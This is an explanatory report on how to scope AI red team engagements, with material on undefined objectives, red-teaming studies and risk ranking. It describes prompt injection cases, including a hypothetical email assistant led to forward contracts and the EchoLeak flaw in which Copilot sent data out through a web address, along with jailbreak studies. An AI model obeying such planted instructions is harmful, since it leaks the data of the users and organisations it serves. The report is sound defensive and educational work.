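# Scoping AI red team engagements by risk, and the problem of undefined objectives

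## What an AI red team engagement is and what its scope decides

An AI red team engagement is a test in which people, often with automated tools, attack an AI system to find out how it fails. It has a client or system owner, a start date, an end date and a report. Its *scope* defines which systems, risks, attackers, methods and dates it covers and which it leaves out.

An AI red team engagement needs a scope because a system that accepts ordinary language accepts too many different inputs for a team to try them all. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), a manual for companies that build or supply AI systems, therefore recommends deciding where to focus effort based on the system's actual risks.

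### Where the practice comes from

The term "red team" comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems, and the idea spread through cybersecurity. In that field, a red team copies a real attacker's methods to get into a building or a network, while defenders (the blue team) try to keep it out.

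AI developers borrowed the term and broadened its meaning. In August 2023, at the hacker conference DEF CON, the White House co-hosted a competition in which thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. One challenge was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number. Only the second looks much like a break-in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected at the time that red teaming by typing prompts had lost some of the term's cybersecurity meaning. CSET said this approach tended to focus on misuse and malfunction, neglected theft of the model or its data, and ignored AI systems that don't take language as input.

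More recent guidance covers both sides. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, which is best known for its lists of common software security flaws, includes toxic output, bias and confident falsehoods alongside data leakage and tampering with training data. With a range this broad, a client may expect a break-in attempt and receive a study of toxic output, or the reverse, and policy definitions are vague enough to allow either. OWASP therefore asks everyone involved to agree on the specific scope and objectives beforehand.

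### The vocabulary, applied to an email assistant

A company's staff might use an email assistant that runs on a large language model. It reads and summarises incoming messages, drafts replies and can send them. The assistant is an *agent*, unlike a chatbot that only produces text, because it takes actions through a tool (the mail account).

Now a stranger sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with a line telling the assistant to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows that instruction. This is *prompt injection*, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates instructions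 from content the model should only read. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls this version indirect because the attacker hides the text in something the model will read later. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input.

The story of the stolen contract is a *risk scenario*, a concrete account of what could go wrong in a system, where, and what damage it would do. A *threat model* is broader and describes the system, who might cause harm through it, how, and with what effect. For the email assistant, it would include the stranger, an employee with a grudge, and perhaps a well-meaning employee who trusts a false summary and quotes a customer the wrong price. One threat model usually produces several risk scenarios.

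*Expected loss* is the probability of a harmful event in a given period multiplied by its cost. In an invented example, the contract theft has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $500,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The same company's canteen-menu chatbot might have a 50% chance of an embarrassing failure that costs $200 to fix, for an expected loss of $100. A *business-critical system* is one whose failure or misuse would seriously harm the organisation's operations, money, legal position or customers. Unlike the menu chatbot, the email assistant qualifies if contracts and customer data pass through the inboxes it reads.

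An *objective* is the question the engagement has to answer, such as whether someone outside the company who can only send email can get the assistant to forward a confidential message. "Test our email assistant" is an *undefined objective*, a goal too broad for the testers to tell when they have met it. The *success criterion* is the result, fixed before testing, that counts as a successful attack. For the first example, it might be that a marked document planted in a test mailbox arrives at an address the testers control. If they send 200 hostile emails and the document arrives 12 times, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that meet the criterion, is 6%. A rate is more useful than a yes or no because language models vary from run to run, so an attack that fails in the test can succeed a week later.

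The *rules of engagement* are the agreed document that sets out what testers may do, to which targets and at what times, and when they must stop. For the assistant, they might allow hostile mail to six test mailboxes, forbid any mail to real customers, and require testers to stop if a genuine message leaves the company.

A *tester-day* is one day of one tester's work, so two testers working for ten days make 20. Counting in days is safer than counting in systems. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the scoping chapter of a standard by experienced penetration testers (people whom organisations hire to break into their computers), gives an example. A client pays $100,000 for a test of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. Another client wants a single business-critical application tested at the same rate. The application also counts as one address but takes far more work, so a firm that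 accepts the price has a motive to skimp. The chapter also adds 20% to any time estimate for interruptions, which would turn 20 tester-days into 24. The company might reserve four of the 24 for *open-ended testing*, exploration without a set objective, in case the assistant does something unexpected with calendar invitations, for example.

### Neighbouring tests and the questions they answer

In a penetration test, testers look for weaknesses an intruder could exploit and work out how far the intruder could get. On the email assistant, they might look for a way to take over the server or steal a login. A red team starts with an adversary and a harm, then checks whether that adversary could cause the harm despite the current defences.

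In practice, a good penetration test and a good red team engagement can look alike, so a client learns little from which name the contract uses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Penetration Testing vs. Red Teaming* judges a red team by improvements in the client's security and explicitly rejects counting vulnerabilities or compromised machines. Under PTES, each penetration test should similarly pursue a goal tied to the client's business, and finding unpatched systems doesn't count as one. The clearest difference for AI is probably that a red team also looks for harmful or false answers that the system gives without anyone breaking in, which a conventional penetration test would ignore.

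A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with fixed scoring, used to compare a model with other models or with its own previous version. The company could use one to choose between two models for its assistant, but no public benchmark includes the contents of this company's inbox. Automated tools that work through a stored list of attacks are similarly limited. They cover known attacks quickly and repeatably, as the Japan AI Safety Institute explains, but they miss attacks that depend on the particular system. Red teams often run these tools early on and then continue by hand.

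A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether the model behind the assistant could write a convincing fraudulent email or find a flaw in a piece of code. A positive result might matter a great deal to the model's developer, but it wouldn't establish that anyone can turn the assistant against the company. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop it held with government, academic and industry participants, found the distinction between capability evaluation and red teaming particularly unclear and noted that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Someone commissioning a test can check whether its objective is to find out what the model can do, or whether a person can make the deployed system do what its owner has forbidden.

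### The stages, and who decides what

Published work on AI red teaming offers little guidance on scoping. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when scoping happens. The count probably exaggerates the neglect, since researchers who attack a model for a paper often have no client to agree a scope with. Still, anyone who wants a scoping procedure has to take it from official guides and older security practice.

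**Choosing the system.** In the Japanese guide, the AI system's manager or the security department proposes the engagement, with a purpose, schedule and cost, and senior management decides whether to approve it. OWASP tells beginners to start with the applications that are most critical to the business or that handle sensitive data. The system's manager then finds the budget and hires outside testers if the company lacks the skills.

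The sources disagree about who should define the scope. Sinha and colleagues have the host organisation define the scope, the desired outcomes and the priority of threats, with the red team contributing its experience. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team determine the scope in consultation with the other parties, and wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the system's manager. Both positions have merit, because the owner knows which failure would hurt most but may also prefer that nobody examine a certain component too closely.

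The Japanese procedure for writing risk scenarios eases the conflict by dividing the work. The attack planner proposes ways to attack the system. Data scientists and security staff judge whether each is feasible and how far the damage would spread. The system's manager and the risk department then work out what that damage would mean for the business. In the guide's example, a language model writes operating-system commands that another system executes. The technical staff see that an injected prompt could shut everything down, and the business side works out that this could mean lost sales, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. All this happens after the team has drawn up its first plan, so the schedule may have to change.

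The statement of work and the rules of engagement are easy to confuse. A *statement of work* is a commercial document that specifies the work and the hours. PTES requires a signed one for anything the client requests beyond the original scope or after the end date. The *rules of engagement* govern conduct. According to *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, they are set before the test starts and give the team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. For the email assistant, "24 tester-days, report by the end of June" belongs in the statement of work, and "hostile mail to the six test mailboxes only" belongs in the rules. Working a 25th day would create a billing problem, but sending an attack to a real customer would break the rules and possibly the law.

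Sources differ on where the scope belongs. PTES separates it from the rules of engagement, with the scope covering what the team tests and the rules covering how. Sinha and colleagues include the scope and threat model in the rules. It hardly matters which document contains the scope, as long as one of them does and both sides have agreed to it.

During testing, the attack planner decides which attacks to run and in what order, and the team records what it sent and what came back. The host and testers have already agreed when to stop and whom to call. If the team finds something urgent, it tells the owner at once instead of waiting for the report.

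The Japanese guide calls for two reports. The testers write the first, which covers their attacks, the evidence and possible remedies. The system's manager uses it to write the final report, which adds the business impact and may go to senior management. Anyone judging an engagement from outside should ask for the testers' report as well, because the manager who writes the final one is responsible for the system being tested.

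After the test, the manager plans the repairs, management approves them, and someone checks that they work, attacking the system again if necessary. PTES advises testing firms to put a time limit on retests in the contract, so a client with slow developers should negotiate that limit early. Later changes to the model or its standing instructions justify a new test.

### One product, two reports

Suppose the company commissions two engagements on its email assistant, from two firms, with the same budget. The results below are invented.

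| | Harmful-text engagement | Mail-theft engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does the assistant produce abusive or false text when an employee asks for drafts and summaries? | Can an outsider who can only send email get the assistant to forward a confidential message? |
| Attacker | An employee typing requests | A stranger sending mail |
| Covered | The model and its chat window | The whole assistant, able to send, on six test mailboxes |
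| Left out | Mail from strangers; the sending function | Tone and accuracy of drafts and summaries |
| Success criterion | A reviewer finds that the text breaks the company's content policy or misstates the source email | A planted document reaches an address the testers control |
| Result | 11 of 400 attempts (2.75%) | 12 of 200 attempts (6%) |
| Likely repair | A stricter output filter; a reminder to check summaries | The employee must approve anything that leaves the company |

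Both reports could accurately be titled "AI red team assessment of the email assistant", but their percentages count different events, so you can't meaningfully compare or average them. Every sentence in the harmful-text report would be accurate, yet a director who read only that report would learn about some bad drafts but not that a stranger can pull contracts out of an inbox.

The harmful-text scope is also the more familiar kind. Most exercises examine a model in isolation from the system around it, according to CSET, and an isolated model has no mailbox to steal from. The mail-theft engagement, however, would miss an employee quoting a wrong price from a false summary. Neither firm tested for an employee with a grudge, who already has an account and knows which contracts are worth taking. Unless both reports list that omission, someone who reads both could easily conclude that the company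 had covered everything.

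## What goes wrong when the objective is undefined

Suppose the company hires a third firm and asks it only to "test our email assistant". The firm gets 24 tester-days, the six test mailboxes and permission to try anything that stays inside them. Without an objective, the testers have to choose what to attack, what counts as a success and when to move on. They make these choices one at a time, on paid days, and may never write them down.

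SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) describes several engagements by the firm's own consultants that went wrong in this way. The article names no clients, gives no numbers and doesn't specify how many of the engagements involved AI, so it is evidence that these failures happen but not of how often. SpecterOps sells well-scoped engagements, so it also has a reason to present scoping as decisive. Still, its account fits what researchers found in public AI exercises, which outsiders can examine more easily.

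### Effort drifts to whatever is easiest to break

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six public exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the 2023 DEF CON competition. Some goals were specific, such as Anthropic's search for national security risks, but broad goals such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common. Nobody can list every risk in a general-purpose model, so the developers hoped that testers who were free to choose what to try would find different problems.

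Anthropic once paid crowdworkers (people who do short tasks online) to attack an early model, and later published 38,961 of their attacks. It told them to "make the AI behave badly", which *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a very broad brief. Some of the testers were short of time and kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there.

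If any bad answer counts, testers have good reason to choose easy attacks. Testers in the crowdsourced exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Getting the model to tell another offensive joke is a safe use of a few minutes, while trying to extract private data might take the whole session and fail. Because the harder attempt earns no extra credit, risks that take more work to attack may go untested.

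The six cases can't show how much of the drift comes from the broad goal itself. The crowdworkers had little time and limited expertise as well as broad instructions, whereas expert teams had more time, and two of the exercises lasted six to seven months. Giving a crowd open-ended instructions and ample time would help separate the causes, but none of the six cases included such a test.

In a report on the email assistant, drift might look like 31 variations on an insulting reply and one paragraph about forwarding mail. A reader should ask how many attempts the testers made in each area, including the failures. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell an area the testers attacked a hundred times without success from one they never tested.

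### Days go on choosing targets

SpecterOps has seen engagements lose days of testing to access problems, unclear priorities and scattered communication. The resulting reports often contained many valid observations but gave less confidence about the one or two questions the client's leaders cared about. In another engagement, the client let the testers explore broadly while its product was changing quickly, and several early lines of attack became irrelevant before the work ended. AI products are probably especially prone to this because an owner can switch the underlying model or rewrite its standing instructions in an afternoon.

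Suppose the two testers on the email assistant spend their first four days working out whether to concentrate on the mailbox, the calendar or the chat window. That uses eight of the 24 tester-days, a third of the total. Some of this time is necessary, since any team has to learn how a system works before attacking it. But the time they spend guessing what the client would care about is wasted, because the client could have told them in a meeting.

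Too many objectives can cause the same trouble. When clients bring two or three, SpecterOps finds that the team ends up choosing between them during the engagement. The firm therefore builds each engagement around one primary objective and takes up others only after resolving it.

This failure can show up in the testers' activity log. If the report describes the sending function as the most important part of the assistant, but the log shows no attack on that function until day eight, the team may well have spent the first week deciding what to attack. One or two attempts on each of many components, with no sustained attack on any of them, also suggest this.

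### People disagree about what the engagement tested

In one SpecterOps engagement, the scope was so broad that people at the client came away with different ideas of what the work was supposed to prove. The technical findings were meaningful, but the client was confused about what the team had tested and how the client's leaders should interpret the results. A specific question, such as whether an attacker could reach a particular asset, would have given everyone the same starting point.

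Government policy can also leave the objective of red-teaming undefined. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, "limitations" and risks from misuse, which together cover almost any disappointing result. The definition didn't specify an attacker, a threshold for failure, or whether the "system" was the model alone or the whole product. Feffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it also left open which risks an exercise should catch, who besides the developers should take part, what resources they should have, and how they should report their findings.

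The order's definition had to be general because it covered every kind of AI system, and the detail was supposed to come later. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that the order called on NIST to develop rigorous standards for red-team testing. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the definition no longer has force.

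The organisers of a red-teaming contest at DEF CON 2024 had no standard definition of a flaw in a model, so they used the model card, a document that describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that a flaw was behaviour that significantly violated the card, and that participants also had to show their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. Even with that rule, judges spent the whole weekend assessing submissions by hand.

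Another shortcut is to borrow a published list of risks. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public evaluations of AI, tested one such list with a US government partner at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The list was NIST AI 600-1, the US standards agency's profile of generative AI risks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written partly by members of Humane Intelligence, gives the exercise's two objectives as assessing the vulnerabilities of AI products from four owners and judging whether the profile was useful as a framework. The testers tried to produce bad behaviour in six risk categories and then assessed the categories.

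The results became public through the press when Wired reported them in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells the story, identifies the government partner as NIST. The participants, about 40 researchers, found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. But some of the NIST categories were reportedly too vaguely defined to be useful.

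For example, one of the harms was an unhealthy emotional bond between a user and an AI tool. Two careful testers could read the same affectionate conversation and disagree about whether it qualified. Kennedy and colleagues cite a broader criticism that popular lists of risks are too general for most engagements because norms differ between settings. Along with the category of harm, testers need to know what that harm would look like in the product they are testing.

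The evidence from this exercise is limited because nobody published the full report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the team wrote a report that never came out. Outsiders can't check which categories failed, or whether better definitions would have changed what the testers found.

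Anyone who suspects that people disagree about what was tested can ask the security lead, the product owner and a director separately to complete the sentence "We tested whether...". A warning sign in the report is a summary that discusses the assistant's "security" when the methods chapter shows that testers only typed into the chat window.

### The testing tool supplies the missing objective

Testers without an objective may simply start with the software they have. CSET surveyed 23 tools for AI red-teaming and related evaluation. Its main point was that each tool has a built-in threat model, because the developers had to assume a certain kind of target, attacker and harm.

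The substitution can happen without anyone deciding on it when a team picks a tool for convenience. The tool's stored prompts determine which attacks the team tries, its scoring method determines what counts as success, and its summary percentage becomes the report's headline. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection. If the third firm runs Garak on the email assistant, it will get a result about prompt injection whether or not that was the company's main worry. CSET gives the example of a tool that tests whether an office assistant can be tricked into emailing confidential data. Its results wouldn't fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own, which could happen with well-meaning users and no attacker.

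More than half of the tools used an AI model to judge whether a response was acceptable, and none provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring. CSET found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. A company that never defined a harmful answer may therefore get its definition from a scoring model that nobody has checked.

More flexible tools solve only part of the problem. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets a team build its own evaluation, but the team has to provide the test data and write the code, so teams without programmers may be limited to the built-in options. Even with a flexible framework, a person still has to decide which failures to look for, as CSET noted after DEF CON 2024.

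Ready-made collections of hostile prompts carry assumptions too. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate such datasets. The practitioners' view of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular users. The datasets also define harm differently. AdvBench, a set of 500 hostile strings, defines it as a violation of the model's safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. An assistant might do well on both and still forward a contract to a stranger.

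CSET found the tools it surveyed through contacts in the red-teaming community and examined their design, but didn't follow engagements that used them. The survey therefore explains how a tool could end up determining what an engagement tests, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Possible signs in a red team's report are risk categories that exactly match the tool's menu, or a methods chapter that names the software but no attacker.

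### Findings are valid, but no decision depends on them

Suppose the testers show that the email assistant will write a rude limerick about the chief executive. The company can reproduce the result, but it never decided whether such output matters, so it discusses the finding instead of fixing the problem. SpecterOps recommends dropping an objective if the organisation wouldn't change anything after a successful attack.

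Much of the research on AI red teaming deals with disputed harms of this kind. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 study also sorted 104 papers by the type of risk they examined. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people disagree about, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with failures that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both types, and two covered neither. Disputed harms can matter a great deal, but a client has to decide how to define them and how serious they are before a test can settle anything.

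Sinha and colleagues report a similar criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Critics say researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate with little attention to the consequences, and sometimes extract material that anyone could find with a web search. Blocking attacks that extract such material may not make anyone safer.

All six public exercises in the 2024 comparison found problematic behaviour, including harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model, though developers proposed or adopted other remedies. They often didn't publish the specifics of those remedies, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the remedies had dealt with the risks.

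An undefined objective is easiest to see in the report's recommendations. A recommendation to "strengthen the guardrails" that specifies no component, responsible person or retest suggests that nobody knew what the finding was for. It also helps to ask the system's owner which finding, if any, would have delayed the launch.

### Readers take a clean result as an assurance of safety

Red teaming a model doesn't guarantee that it will be safe afterwards, though people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as that promise. CSET warned against this reading when reporting on its December 2024 workshop, because red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and its results are a snapshot under particular conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, since bugs frequently escape detection,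 particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

An undefined objective makes it easier to read too much into a clean result. Suppose a report on the email assistant says, "In 200 attempts, no outsider who could only send email got the planted document out." A reader can tell who attacked, how, and what they failed to do, and can see that the result doesn't cover an employee with a grudge. (How much reassurance 200 failures should give is a statistical question for later.) If the report only says, "We tested the assistant and found no serious problems," each reader will assume the test covered whatever they were worried about.

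CSET's tool survey illustrates this with a bank vault. A bank might give its red team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker. If the team with lockpicks fails to get in, the bank has learned something about its locks, but not whether a caller could persuade an employee to open the vault. A manager who thinks the test ruled that out will be overconfident.

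The choice of testers can also cause a false clean result. CSET's workshop report lists a mismatch between an exercise's goals and the testers' expertise as one of the blind spots in red teaming. When the objective is undefined, nobody can check for this mismatch, because nobody knows which expertise is needed. Specialists in offensive language might test the assistant for two weeks without thinking of the mail server.

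A reader should be suspicious of any favourable conclusion that doesn't mention an attacker, a method and a number of attempts. "No critical issues" is especially vague if the report never defines "critical".

### How strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence for these failures comes from case reports by vendors, organisers, journalists and researchers working from public documents. These reports tend to overstate the problem, because people seldom write about vague engagements that went well.

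In their count of the literature, Sinha and colleagues found no pre-engagement stage in any AI red team paper. This comes closest to measuring how common the problem is. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning or vulnerability analysis. The cybersecurity papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

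A count like this covers only what authors wrote down, so it can't establish what share of commercial engagements start without a scope. Companies keep most commercial engagements private, and a paper may leave out a planning meeting that took place. The comparison with cybersecurity helps only a little, since the two fields publish different kinds of work. Of the 228 works on AI red teaming that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 190 described automated methods and 38 were manual exercises.

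The same 2026 study includes a controlled comparison that complicates the case against broad goals. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker and the attack method constant and varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

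| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broad instructions had the highest attack success rate and the mid-level instructions had the lowest. More detail reduced success for two kinds of harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model was the attacker, and also when it was the target.

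Vague instructions can raise the success rate by letting attackers drift toward easier examples. An attacker with the goal "physical harm" can choose an easy example, while one with the goal of ricin instructions has to take on a heavily guarded subject. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with broad instructions and 5.3% with specific ones. A client worried about ricin needs the 5.3% figure, even though 13.9% makes the red team look more productive.

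The experiment also didn't include an objective as vague as "test our chatbot", since even its broad instructions named a kind of harm. Its attackers were AI models that had no client and wrote no report, so it provides no evidence about disagreements between stakeholders or findings that nobody uses.

The study does give a sense of how much the choice of question matters. The researchers estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Other parts of the instructions seemed to matter too. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. These last two comparisons are weaker because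 the examples and definitions came with the five original templates, which also differed in other ways. Still, a company that compares success rates from two engagements should check that both teams had the same instructions.

To test this directly, researchers would give similar human teams the same system and the same number of tester-days. Half the teams would receive the instruction "test our email assistant" and the other half a defined question. The researchers would then compare what the system's owners could decide from each report. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with human participants, not as a substitute for them.

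## Ranking AI systems by what their failure would cost

A well-defined objective doesn't help much if it concerns the wrong system. The company could write a precise question about its canteen-menu chatbot, answer it thoroughly in 24 tester-days, and still lose its contracts because the email assistant failed. It has dozens of AI systems and money for two or three engagements a year, so it has to decide which systems to test first.

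### Listing the systems

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, an introductory web page, advises companies to identify every AI system in operation, classify each by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact, and give each a clear owner.

The AI systems a company builds itself are easy to list because someone had to request funding for them. AI inside bought software is harder to spot. A supplier can add an assistant to a payroll package in a routine update, and a new button may be the first sign of it. Purchasing records and suppliers' release notes will reveal some of these features, and asking staff what they use will reveal others.

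Financial institutions in Singapore will soon have a regulatory reason to find out which of their suppliers' products contain AI. The country's central bank issued guidelines on October 7, 2026, that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), and they take effect a year later. Institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed or runs it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains.

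For each system, the inventory should record what data the system can access, what it can do, whose text can reach it, which human checks apply before its output has consequences, and which business process depends on it. These are invented entries for three of the company's systems.

| | Email assistant | Canteen-menu chatbot | Payroll helper in bought software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of IT | Facilities manager | Head of HR |
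| Data reached | All mail and attachments the user can open | This month's menus | Salaries, bank details, home addresses |
| Actions allowed | Drafts and sends mail | None | Changes bank details and pay |
| Whose text reaches it | Anyone who can send an email | Staff | Staff |
| Human check | None before sending | None | A clerk approves each change |
| Process that depends on it | Sales and contracts | Lunch | The monthly pay run |

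The entries should describe what a system's permissions allow, which may be far more than its owner has in mind. The email assistant can open every message the employee has kept, even if the head of IT thinks of it as a tool for summarising the morning's mail. Human checks can also be weaker than they look. For example, a clerk who approves 300 changes the day before payday probably isn't reading them all.

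### OWASP's risk-based scoping

In its 2025 guide, OWASP calls the next step "risk-based scoping". A company decides which applications to test first by their criticality and potential business impact. It considers the language model's job in each one (agent, classifier, summariser, translator or text generator) and what the application can do. Systems that handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes business actions are tested first, so the email assistant and the payroll helper come before the menu chatbot.

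The rule doesn't establish whether a system that reads secrets but can't act on them should rank above one that moves money but has access to little data. The passage is only two bullet points long and contains no scale for criticality. OWASP says that companies commonly begin with an impact analysis and then apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

OWASP has since produced a longer document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which the project's home page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists alongside the 2025 guide. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, announced on July 1, 2026 that version 1.0 was open for public comment. NeuralTrust's summary of the planning phase covers objectives, skills and rules of engagement, which a team settles after someone has picked the system.

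### Working out the impact

Business impact analysis is a more systematic way to judge criticality. Companies have long used it to plan for outages by estimating what they would lose while a system was down. A NIST report, *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy et al., 2025), extends it beyond lost *availability* to lost *confidentiality*, when the wrong people see information, and lost *integrity*, when someone or something alters it. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and threatens to publish them is attacking both availability and confidentiality.

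The analysis starts with the business and works down to the technology. Executives list the products and processes the organisation can't do without, then the assets that make them possible. Each asset inherits the criticality of the functions it supports. Leaders also set out how much risk they will accept. The owner of each system then judges how far it enables a critical function, and what each kind of loss would do to the organisation's mission, finances and reputation. The owner records both the judgement and the reasons for it in a register. (This covers losses to the organisation; harm to other people needs separate treatment.)

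Quinn and colleagues want owners to assume the worst case, such as a shop's website failing on the busiest day of the year, and to consider partial failures too. Considering partial failures suits language models, which usually keep running when they start giving wrong answers. At this stage, owners don't estimate how likely a loss is, because the aim is to find out how bad it would be.

A common scale rates a limited adverse effect as low, a serious one as moderate and a severe one as high. The company might rate the email assistant high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, since staff can read their own mail for a day. It might rate the payroll helper high for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, because clerks can run the payroll by hand. If the company had considered only outages, it would have ranked both systems near the bottom.

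Quinn and colleagues accept that the ratings will be rough. They value consistency over precision, because owners who all use the same criteria can still produce a usable ranking and correct the figures in later rounds.

### Tracing what a minor system can reach

A system with a trivial purpose can have access to something important. Suppose the facilities manager connects the menu chatbot to the staff database so it can warn people about allergens. Its purpose is still to discuss lunch, but if the connection can read the whole database, someone who manipulates the chatbot might extract health details, salaries and home addresses. The chatbot is now as important as the database, because the impact of a failure depends on what the database contains.

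To find such links, a reviewer identifies the processes that would stop or go wrong without each system, and the data and tools the system can read, change or trigger. The reviewer then traces the connections of those processes, data and tools in the same way. Checking permissions is safer than asking the system's owner, who may not know that a connection meant for one table can read the others.

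EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that this is a practical concern. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and it could read any mail and files that the employee using it could read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal internal data by sending a single email. The attacker needed no account, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, instructions in the email could make it collect confidential material and include it in a web address. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, which sent the data out. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public on June 11. Nobody is known to have used it against a real customer.

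The case also shows how an inventory entry can mislead. OWASP says internal applications might be less risky than public ones. Only a company's own staff could log in to Copilot, but outsiders could get text to it by email, so "internal" would have been the wrong entry for its exposure. Copilot also couldn't send email on its own, so an entry that listed only its official tools would have missed how the data got out. The attack evaded Microsoft's filters for hostile instructions and external links, so a company should be slow to rank a system lower on the strength of safeguards that nobody has attacked.

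Poor permissions can lead to damage even without a clever attack on the model. OWASP's guide describes Copilot exploits, shown at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, that mostly relied on weak search permissions in the surrounding systems.

An AI system should inherit importance from the systems it touches only for what its access makes possible. If it inherited their full importance, every assistant in an office where all of them can search the shared drive would be top priority. A chatbot that can read the staff database but not write to it inherits the database's confidentiality rating, but not its integrity rating. If the connection returns only a yes or no on whether today's soup contains nuts, the chatbot inherits almost nothing. Narrowing the connection may also cost less than testing it.

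### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The company now has an idea of the loss each failure could cause, but it still has to consider how likely each one is. Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability along one side and loss along the other. Each risk gets a level on both scales, and the colour of its cell shows its priority. The levels are *ordinal*, which means they show that medium is higher than low, but not by how much.

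A risk matrix is quick to use, and people can discuss it in a meeting without any statistics, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the matrix divides probability into low, medium and high at 0.33 and 0.67, and loss at $33,000 and $67,000. Risk A has a probability of 0.30 and a loss of $60,000, so its expected loss is $18,000. Risk B has a probability of 0.35 and a loss of $34,000, so its expected loss is $11,900. Both losses are medium, but A's probability is low and B's is medium. The matrix therefore gives B the higher priority, even though A's expected loss is about 50% larger.

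Different cut-offs would rank this pair correctly but misrank others. All the risks with an expected loss of 18 lie on a curve, because a lower probability can offset a higher loss. A grid's cells have straight edges, so no choice of cut-offs can make them follow that curve.

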